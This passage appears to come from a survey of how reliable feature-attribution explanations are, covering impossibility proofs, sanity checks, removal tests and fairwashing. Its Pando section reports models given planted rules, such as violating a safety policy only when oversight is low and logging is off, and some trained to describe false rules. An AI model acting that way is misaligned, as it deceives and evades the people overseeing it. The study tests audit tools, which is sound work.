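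Answering a question that covers many possible changes can take a large number of direct queries. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model ever penalizes extra savings within some range of applicants. If it does so for 1% of them, 299 random queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If it does so for one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries for the same chance. If the queries find no cases, some may still exist, but the auditor can estimate an upper limit on how common they are.

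Checking a provider's explanations from outside is harder still. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider auditors or groups of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for inconsistencies. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, and with many inputs the number can be impractically large. Someone with a specific change in mind is therefore better off testing that change than testing the explanation.

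### When an explanation narrows down the model

The impossibility theorem concerns particular questions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines more broadly whether an explanation gives the recipient any information about the model beyond the prediction.

They start with the set of functions that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. Learning the prediction for an input $x_0$ rules out every function with a different output there. Learning the explanation as well rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. An explanation is informative if learning it makes the remaining set less complex.

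They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit noise. Draw $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set $G$ that matches the labels best. The average quality of the match is the Rademacher complexity,

$$R_n(G) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in G} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Big],$$

where "sup" means the highest value over the set and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws. A set that can match any labels has a high complexity, and knowing that the model belongs to it says little about its other outputs.

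An explanation can rule out some possible models and still be uninformative. Decision trees, for example, sort inputs by yes-or-no questions such as "are savings above 8,000 dollars?" Their output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at the applicant's savings, and the remaining trees can fit noise just as well as the full set. An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is also uninformative under this definition. Günther and colleagues point out that it would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would learn anything from it.

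For linear functions, the gradient is very informative, because only one function matches both the prediction and the gradient. If the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable and has bounded outputs, the gradient isn't informative at all. Any function that fits the noise can be changed in a tiny region around $x_0$ to have the required gradient there. Its values at the sampled inputs stay the same, so the complexity doesn't fall. The same problem arises for a straight line with tiny, steep ripples, because the gradient at any point describes the ripple and not the line.

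Gradients become informative if there is a limit both on how steep the function is and on how fast its slope changes; a limit on steepness alone isn't enough. Instead of an overall limit on how fast the slope changes, a developer can certify that, within a stated radius of $x_0$, the gradient changes by no more than a stated multiple of the distance. Combined with a limit on steepness, this also makes the gradient informative.

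Günther and colleagues show that SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses the model's outputs far from $x_0$. SHAP scores depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one value with $x_0$, such as the same savings with a different income. A deep enough tree can fit the noise in regions so small that they avoid all of these inputs. If the tree's depth is limited, it can't do this, and SHAP becomes informative when $n$ is large enough.

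The result holds even for models that add up one deep tree per input, where SHAP gives each input's exact contribution minus that input's average contribution. The applicant then knows how much her 10,000 dollars contributed relative to the average, but 10,001 dollars could contribute a very different amount.

Their proofs for gradients don't settle whether Integrated Gradients is informative, and they say it might behave differently because its paths cover more of the input space. The framework also only determines whether an explanation is informative, not how much it reveals or whether a person could use it. Even a very loose limit on the slope would make gradients count as informative. I therefore think the negative results are more useful than the positive ones.

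### Are trained models this badly behaved?

A bank is unlikely to build the peaked model on purpose, and training may produce much less erratic functions than these proofs allow. Some evidence supports this. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, meaning that their slopes change slowly. *EIS IV: A Spotlight on Feature Attribution/Saliency*, a post on the forum LessWrong that is otherwise critical of these methods, describes how scores on input tokens helped people find inputs that fooled a trained language classifier, although the search took a lot of human effort and stayed close to known examples.

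However, training constrains a model mainly on inputs like those in the data, while the scores also depend on its behaviour on other inputs. Suppose a medical model receives height in both centimetres and inches. The two always agree in the data, but SHAP mixes values from different patients, so it evaluates the model on someone who is 190 centimetres and 60 inches tall. Training never constrained the model's output for such a patient. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this, in which changing a function only where no data occur changes its SHAP scores but none of its predictions on real inputs.

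Networks that perform well on the same task can also have quite different explanations. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and that were trained on the same data from different random starting points. All performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map could still be faithful to its own network. If a method depends only on the function a network computes, as Integrated Gradients does, different maps mean that the functions differ, so we can't tell from good performance alone which function a network computes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

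Bilodeau and colleagues found in experiments that Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing on trained models too. Experiments can only try particular rules for turning scores into answers, while the theorem covers every rule, but these results show that the failures aren't confined to functions invented for a proof. Anyone who defends a score by saying that trained models are well behaved needs evidence about the model in question, such as a limit on how fast its slope changes near the input.

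## How well do the scores match the model when they are tested?

The impossibility theorems don't show whether an attribution method works well on a particular trained model, so researchers have to test it. This is difficult because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary model. Some researchers scramble the model and check whether the explanation changes. Others remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Still others build a model whose decision rule they know in advance.

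### Randomizing the model

A map that stays the same whatever a network has learned can't explain the network's decisions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked for this in image classifiers with two tests. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each step. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The new network memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If the map for a CT scan looks the same after the diagnoses used in training are shuffled, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

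Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues note that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. Since objects have edges, an edge detector often highlights the right object too.

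The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. Its map of scores for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers were randomized. The ranking of the pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when the signs of the scores were included, the correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because the method multiplies by the input. For a linear model with weights (2, 3), an input of (10, 1) and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives scores of (20, 3). With random weights of (−3, 1), it gives (−30, 1). The first feature still has by far the larger score in absolute terms because its value is 10, but it now lowers the output. A display that shows only the size of the scores would look much the same for both models. In images of handwritten digits, the background is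 zero, so the digit stands out whatever the weights are.

Passing the weight test proves little, because a program that prints random noise as a map could pass it perfectly. If the program used the network's weights to seed its random number generator, its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that whether a method passes this kind of test also depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, and even an untrained network may respond to it. If the maps for the trained and untrained networks both highlight the digit, both may be correct, so their similarity doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed. In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images researchers use to test it.

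They therefore designed tasks for which a correct map had to differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group of classes, here the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but both photographs for an untrained network. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to pictures of digits, and the map highlighted whichever one, digit or shape, the network had learned to identify.

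So Guided Backprop does respond to what a network has learned, at least in some tasks, but this doesn't overturn the earlier finding. If a classifier of ordinary photographs breaks, its Guided Backprop maps may still look fine, and an engineer who relies on them could miss the failure. Yona and Greenfeld also looked at only two methods, did not repeat the label test, and based their conclusions on example maps. They do show that a result from these tests applies only to a method on a particular task.

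### Removing the highlighted words

Removal tests examine whether the words with the highest scores matter more to the output than other words. ERASER, a benchmark for language models from 2020, made two measures standard. Comprehensiveness is how far the output probability falls when the top-scored words are missing, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, writes them as

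$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r),$$

where $x$ is the full text and $r$ is the set of top-scored words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Delaunay averages both over several sizes of $r$, from the top 1% to the top 50% of the words.

However, deleting words produces text unlike anything in the training data, so if the output changes, the cause may be the damage to the text rather than the loss of those particular words. Replacing each word with a placeholder doesn't solve this. In one of Delaunay's experiments, the placeholder made random words look more important than deletion did, lowering the output probability by 0.30 on average instead of 0.20. It made the words that SHAP had scored highest look less important, with an average drop of 0.58 instead of 0.66.

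One remedy is to retrain the model. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, researchers remove the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. The new network is used to missing pixels, but it is not the network that the explanation was about. Suppose a classifier recognizes zebras by their stripes, although the savannah behind them would work just as well. Without the stripes, the new network learns to use the savannah, and its accuracy is hardly lower than the original's. The highlight on the stripes would then score badly on ROAR, even though it was right about the original network. Retraining a large language model for each explanation method would also be far too expensive.

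F-Fidelity (2025) needs less computation because it only fine-tunes the model, continuing its training briefly so that it gets used to inputs with missing parts. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object that this still takes hours for each dataset and measures how faithful the explanation would be to a model that understood such inputs. An auditor needs to know how faithful the explanation is to the model people are using.

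Another approach is to remove words only with some probability. Two measures from 2024 use each word's score as the probability of keeping it or, for the opposite test, of removing it. They remove a word by setting its embedding to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that such tests favour methods with higher average scores, because higher scores keep more of the text.

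For example, suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while another gives the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 50% of them on average and the second keeps 36%. The method that keeps more will usually preserve the output better. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to whatever power brings their average to a chosen target. After this correction, the two methods have identical scores.

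Researchers can run the model in two ways after removing part of the text. If the model recomputes its attention weights, it can use words it didn't use before, so the test shows which words could be useful to it. If researchers keep the weights from the original run, the test stays closer to how the model processed the original text. The choice matters when two passages contain the same fact and the model would use one if the other were removed.

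### Comparing the highlight with random words

Basu and Chakraborty left the model unchanged and compared each explanation with chance. Their example is the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", to which a model gives a score of 0.78 for "positive". The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". If only these two words remain, the score is 0.72, so the sufficiency is 0.06, which looks excellent. But the model gives an empty review a score of 0.50, so there was only 0.28 to lose. They therefore calculate how much of this signal remains:

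$$\text{retained} = \frac{s(r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)} = \frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} \approx 0.79.$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(r)$ is the score when only the highlighted words are left intact, and $s(\varnothing)$ is the score for an empty text. A second version of the calculation replaces the other words with words from different reviews instead of deleting them. This keeps the text at its normal length, although it is still not a normal sentence. The last step is to repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words and count how many the highlighted words beat.

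| | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Signal retained | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| p-value | 5/51, about 0.10 | 17/51, about 0.33 |

The p-value is the probability of doing this well if the highlighted words were just another random set. If $b$ of the $M$ random sets do at least as well as the highlighted words, it is

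$$p = \frac{1 + b}{M + 1}.$$

The highlighted words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as strong evidence of faithfulness. But the other four sets did at least as well as the highlighted words, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. To reach that threshold with 50 random sets, the highlighted words have to beat at least 49.

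They ran the test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: judging short film reviews, judging long ones, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they used 500 examples and kept the top 20% of the tokens. The scores came from gradients or from the model's attention weights, averaged over all layers.

Basu and Chakraborty count an average win rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness. For attention scores, deletion and replacement gave win rates on opposite sides of 55% in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, where the highlighted words beat 86.4% of the random sets with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have called the explanations either clearly faithful or worse than random. For gradient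 scores on the same model and task, the two tests gave almost the same result, 83.7% and 83.4%.

Neither test is consistently stricter. On the long film reviews, most models had higher win rates with replacement than with deletion, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method, the win rate with deletion was below 50%, so the highlighted words did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient scores, and they make up half of all the gradient results. But several of the 18 may be no different from chance, because nine were above 45% and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for some of their other results extend up to about five points in each direction.

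Other scores are clearly bad. In the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" film review, the gradient for one of the Llama models was highest for the word "a" and beat none of the random sets. A gradient still correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to each word's embedding, but here it was a poor guide to which words could support the output on their own.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more than the choice of removal. On the sentence task, gradient scores for GPT-2, the smallest and oldest of the models, had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three different prompts. GPT-2 got only 31% to 34% of these questions right, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Even a model this weak computes its answers somehow, but results for it may be of little use for judging explanations of models that can do the task.

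These win rates are averages, and they are much less informative about any single explanation. Basu and Chakraborty call a combination "faithful" if its win rate is above 60%. A single explanation that beats 30 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 60%, has a p-value of 21/51, or about 0.41.

They also report the share of individual explanations that were statistically significant for BERT, an older language model. For Integrated Gradients, the share was 0% on all five datasets. For plain gradients, it was 57% on long film reviews and 0% on the other four datasets. The design of the test may be part of the reason. They used 100 random sets for BERT, so no p-value can be below 1/101. Their correction for testing many examples at once requires about 50 out of 500 explanations to reach this minimum before any counts as significant. A share of 0% therefore doesn't mean that every explanation was wrong,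 and more random sets would give a fairer answer.

Comparing the scores with chance greatly changes the conclusions. In a separate experiment on written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps instead of words. They compared their method with ERASER's comprehensiveness measure, counting any value above 0.5 as a pass, and found different results in 53 cases. Of these, 49 passed on comprehensiveness but not on their own method. For example, Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of common-sense questions, but its win rate was only 19%. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer, so the high value was not evidence about the particular steps that the explanation had picked out.

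### Agreement with people

The sentence task comes with words that people marked as the reason for the correct answer, so Basu and Chakraborty could also measure plausibility. For each example, they divided the number of words that were in both the person's marked words and the explanation by the number that were in either. They then checked whether explanations with more overlap also had higher win rates.

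They found no such relationship. Across three models and both scoring methods, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03. On this evidence, an explanation that agrees with people's reasons is no more likely to be faithful than one that doesn't. With about 400 examples per model, the tests could detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weaker one may exist. The result also covers only one task, which one of the three models, GPT-2, could hardly do.

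Delaunay found a similar pattern when he compared several methods on the same kind of task, using a small model. Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in the output, agreed best with people, who had marked 59% of its top words. It also had the lowest comprehensiveness, 0.59 compared with 0.66 for the best method. All the methods did far better than random scores on both measures, so agreement with people isn't completely uninformative, but the method that agreed best with people was not the most faithful.

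Tests of explanations can also depend on judgements of plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty recommend trusting a verdict when deletion and replacement agree. To support this, they looked at cases where they considered the correct verdict known, including four short reviews in which the gradient had picked "a" or "uses" instead of the adjectives. Both kinds of removal gave these explanations a win rate of zero. But the reason for regarding "a" as a wrong answer is that it doesn't express an opinion, which is itself a judgement of plausibility. To know the right answer without relying on plausibility, researchers have to build it into the model.

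### Models with a known rule

The most direct way to test the scores is to write the network by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small networks that each carry out one simple kind of reasoning, just as software engineers test one function at a time. In one network, the weight of a person's salary in a credit score depends on whether the person is old or young. In another, one input cancels the effect of a second. For example, a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug to reduce fever. Lee and colleagues write the networks by hand because a network trained on data that follow a rule doesn't necessarily learn that rule.

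However, knowing the network's formula doesn't always settle what the correct score is. One of their tests is based on a heart rate of zero. This is a strong sign that something is wrong, so they expect a good method to give it a nonzero score. Integrated Gradients can't do this when the reference is zero, just as it can't give black pixels a nonzero score when the reference is a black image. It can when the reference is a normal heart rate, so whether it passes the test may depend on which reference the user chooses.

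Delaunay stated the rule in the model's instructions instead. The models he tested return probabilities for a fixed list of options and write no text. He gave them notes about routine medical cases and told them to classify a note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Ordinary medical knowledge gives a model no reason to react to this word, so a correct explanation should identify it as the cause of the classification. He used 86 such cases and scored the explanations only where the model had followed the rule. This mattered because the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed it only 34% of the time.

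With one code word, every method ranked that word first. When two code words were present and either was enough to signal an emergency, deleting one left the probability of an emergency at 97% or more. Leave-one-out ranked only 71% of the code words in its top two places. LIME, which randomly deletes many combinations of words and fits a linear model to the results, ranked 89% of them there, and SHAP ranked all of them there. With three code words, the figures were 64% for leave-one-out, 57% for LIME and 100% for SHAP. SHAP does well because it includes combinations in which the other code words are absent.

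Like Integrated Gradients, however, SHAP gives two code words equal credit whether either is enough or the model needs both. Running the model on all four combinations can separate these cases. Let $f_{12}$ be the output with both words, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the outputs with only one, and $f_0$ the output with neither. The interaction is

$$f_{12} - f_1 - f_2 + f_0.$$

This is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ if either word is enough, and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ if the model needs both. With a more general version of this calculation, Delaunay correctly identified the two-word "either" rule in 82% of the cases using probabilities, and in all of them using log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Log-odds help because they still change noticeably when a probability rises from, say, 97% to 99.9%.

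These results don't cover gradient methods, which Delaunay didn't test. They also don't show whether an explanation can reveal something a model learned in training, because the rule was part of the input.

### Rules hidden in the weights

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained hidden decision rules into the weights of 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Each copy made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from inputs that listed ten fields. Its rule was a random decision tree that used one to four of those fields. For example, a copy might decide to violate a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. They kept only copies that gave the right answer at least 95% of the time.

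They also trained a third of the copies to describe their true rule and a third to describe a false rule based on entirely different fields. The rest had no training in explaining themselves.

To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs, with the model's decision and the tool's output for each. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule that might explain the decisions, and GPT-4.1 used this rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows how often these predictions were correct, with a margin of error of about two points.

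| Added to the ten examples | Untrained to explain (%) | Describes true rule (%) | Describes false rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own account | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model described its true rule, its own account was the best source for predictions. When that account was missing or false, the two gradient-based methods improved the predictions by roughly 3 to 5 points. Neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing gave a reliable improvement. Sparse autoencoders break down a model's internal activity into features that researchers can label, and circuit tracing follows the influence of such features through the model to the output.

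The improvement looks small partly because the predictions also required the exact thresholds. Someone who knows that risk matters still has to find out whether the limit is 70 or 80. Relevance patching was much better at identifying the fields. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if the proposed rule names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. In the models without training in explanation, relevance patching raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For trees with four fields, it raised the score from 34.0% to 56.7%, while prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

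The scores were also examined directly, to check that GPT-5.1 wasn't simply bad at using some of the tools. In the car-buying models, whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores beyond what the field's name and value explained, compared with 19% for plain gradients and about 2% or less for the sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder scores either depended much more on which field it was than on whether the model used it, or had hardly any pattern.

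Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that finds decision trees that fit the same ten examples and lets these trees vote on each new input. It uses no information from inside the model, yet its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about the same as with plain gradients. The program has an advantage because it was designed for rules that are decision trees, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know the form of the rule. Still, the result shows that some of the information that the gradients added was already in the examples.

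Explanations also do better on this test if they help predict other decisions. But an explanation can be right about one decision without showing what the model would decide in another case, as with the refused loan.

### From planted rules to ordinary behaviour

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are simpler than those an auditor would encounter. The fields have names and appear explicitly in the input, and no rule uses more than four of them. A medical assistant's advice about warfarin may instead depend on the tone of the question or a combination of many phrases, neither of which is a single field that can be highlighted. A method that finds planted fields could therefore miss such influences.

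Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failures in their tests generalise better than its successes, because a tool that fails in such a favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is reasonable for gradients, which researchers compute afresh for each model, but less so for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders in this study came from an existing collection, which was built for Gemma 2 before the researchers planted any rules in the model. They may lack features for something the model learned afterwards, and could do better on behaviour it had from the start.

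The way a model acquires a rule may matter too. Each of the 720 copies learned a single rule from 100,000 examples, through changes to a small number of added weights. Ordinary behaviour develops throughout training, alongside everything else the model learns. A developer could plant a rule in a copy of the actual medical assistant and check whether the highlights reveal it. Success would show that the method can find a planted rule in a network of that size, but the advice about warfarin didn't come from a planted rule, so the highlights on that answer could still be wrong.

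## Can the scores change while the output stays the same?

The output of $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of $x$, so its graph looks like a straight line. But its gradient, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, varies between −9 and 11. At $x = 0$ the gradient is 11, and at $x = 0.00314$ it is −9, although the output has risen by only 0.003. Both scores correctly describe the effect of a tiny increase in $x$, though a user who saw them would probably think the method was broken.

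Averaging over nearby inputs removes the ripple. With enough noisy copies and a noise level of 0.003, SmoothGrad gives a score between 0.89 and 1.11 everywhere. Whether this is better than the plain gradient depends on the size of the change the user cares about. If $x$ rises from 0 to 0.1, the output rises by 0.095, close to the 0.1 that a slope of 1 predicts and far from the 1.1 that the gradient predicts. If $x$ rises from 0 to only 0.0001, the output rises by 0.0011, as the gradient predicts, and the smoothed score is too low by a factor of about ten.

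### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues explained this kind of instability with geometry in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). The inputs that give the same output form a surface, much as points of the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient in a new direction without changing the output.

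The scores can change while the output stays the same, as in a two-input version of the ripple, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$. At (0, 0) the output is 0 and the gradient is (1, 10), so $x_2$ gets ten times the score of $x_1$. At (−0.01, 0.00157) the output is still 0, but the gradient is about (1, 0), so $x_2$ gets a score near 0.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn. If $n(p)$ is the gradient at $p$, rescaled to length 1, then

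$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0),$$

where $d$ is the shortest distance between the two inputs along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. On a flat surface the curvature is zero, so the direction can't change. On a very curved one the limit can be useless. In the example it is about 100, although two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

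Many image networks are built from the function $\max(0, x)$, which has a kink at zero where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced it with $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$, which rounds off the kink. A smaller $\beta$ rounds it more, and the largest possible curvature shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. They use the rounded network only to compute the explanation, while the original network makes the decisions. This takes one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. They proved that their method is equivalent to SmoothGrad for a network with one layer, but for deeper networks they only observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

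In one test, barely visible changes to photographs made their explanation maps match those of different photographs, while the predicted class never changed. The map for a dog, for example, took on the shape of a cat. This worked for six methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with 100 images each. Smoothing brought back the original maps, and manipulating the smoothed maps was possible but much harder.

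### Earlier experiments on images

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) reported the first experiments of this kind, using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 brightness levels left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes altered the scores more. In a picture of a truck, they moved the highest scores to a cloud above it. Of the three explanation methods tested, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

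Part of the reason is the number of inputs. Suppose a model depends on a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with equal weights whose squares add up to 1. If someone changes every value by 0.01 in the worst direction, the sum moves by almost 4. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only 0.01, because they mostly cancel.

Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the network was fragile, not that the explanation methods were broken. A gradient describes the network's sensitivity at one input, and it did so correctly both before and after the change.

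Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed only how the input was encoded. One network took handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second took the same digits with every value lowered by 1, and had constants in its first layer adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same outputs and gradients, so plain gradients gave the same maps for both, but gradient times input and LRP gave different ones. SmoothGrad averages another method's maps, so it has the same fault as that method.

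Integrated Gradients failed with a reference of zero because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps were based on different reference images. It passed when the reference was a black image in both encodings. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the uniform "black" reference failed too, because it no longer represented the original black image. Gradient times input has no stated reference, so users get no warning that a temperature of 10 degrees Celsius would get a very different score if the software recorded it as 283 kelvin.

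### Language models

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the software company Workday tested how edits that real users might make affect explanations. They used two small older models, BERT and RoBERTa, and four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to classify film reviews and news articles. They scored the words by leaving them out one at a time, then counted how often an edit changed the top-scored word.

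| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | 2.7% to 3.0% | 2.1% to 2.2% |

Among edits that left the predicted label unchanged, the top word changed in 47.1% of cases for BERT and 7.5% for the largest Llama model. The rates across all edits were similar (47.5% and 8.3%).

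The improvement is smaller than it looks. Deleting a fifth of the words can remove the top word, and the explanation then has to change. For edits that keep the meaning, both groups were already stable. Model confidence could also explain some of the gap. If a large model is almost certain of its answer whichever word is missing, all the scores are close to zero. The researchers broke ties in favour of the leftmost word, so an uninformative explanation could count as stable. Comparing only cases with the same label doesn't rule this out.

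Other recent tests are less reassuring. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) scores the turns of a conversation by how much they contributed to an unsafe reply. After the user's turns were reworded, the new scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.419 with the old ones. However, the test kept the assistant's replies fixed, and the model might not have given those replies to the reworded messages. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is vulnerable to attacks like the older ones on image classifiers. Targeted changes altered its explanation maps but not its predictions.

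*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds random noise to the embeddings of Phi-3, a small language model, and measures how much each token's score varies. Scores from HETA, the paper's own method, varied least. However, a method with smaller scores will vary less unless all the scores share a common scale, so low variation alone is weak evidence of stability.

### Explanations that a developer can shape

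A developer has more freedom than someone who can only edit inputs, because many different models make the same decisions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's decisions on real data determine its slope only in the directions in which the data vary. The developer can choose the slope freely in other directions.

Suppose a bank's form records age in two fields that always agree. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ then give the same output for every real applicant, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). The two derivatives must still add up to 1, the effect of being a year older, so an auditor who changes both fields together gets the same answer from all three models.

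SHAP and LIME have a similar weakness because they run the model on artificial combinations of inputs. A model that discriminates against real applicants can get innocent-looking scores if it behaves differently on those combinations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 demonstration of this. It also cites a proof that such deception, known as fairwashing, remains possible even if everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

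A provider may not need to alter the model to change the scores. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that when several explanations are valid, the provider can choose the one that suits its interests. With Integrated Gradients, for example, age always gets a score of zero if the reference applicant is the same age as the real one. That score is correct for the comparison, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the bank penalizes age.

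An auditor who didn't choose the method can't treat a reassuring explanation as independent evidence. It helps to agree on the method, reference and settings before the provider sees any results, and to test realistic changes directly on the model.

Some manipulation is detectable. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack on SHAP and LIME, and its proposed measure always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Each explanation named a single most important input, which is a fairly easy case.

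### When methods disagree

An auditor could also compare several methods and trust whatever they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that the methods often agree on little. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, so the researchers based their measures of agreement on these.

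They then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on datasets of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods had fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in common at the same rank. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves the others down, so two lists can share 10 of 11 words and have none at the same rank. Still, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven facts about a defendant in roughly opposite orders.

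On the data about defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected from their definitions, since plain gradients measure slope and Integrated Gradients measures contribution.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, most of whom used explanation methods, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for their choices were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%) and that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Fitting someone's intuition makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. Only two of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work suggested measuring faithfulness.

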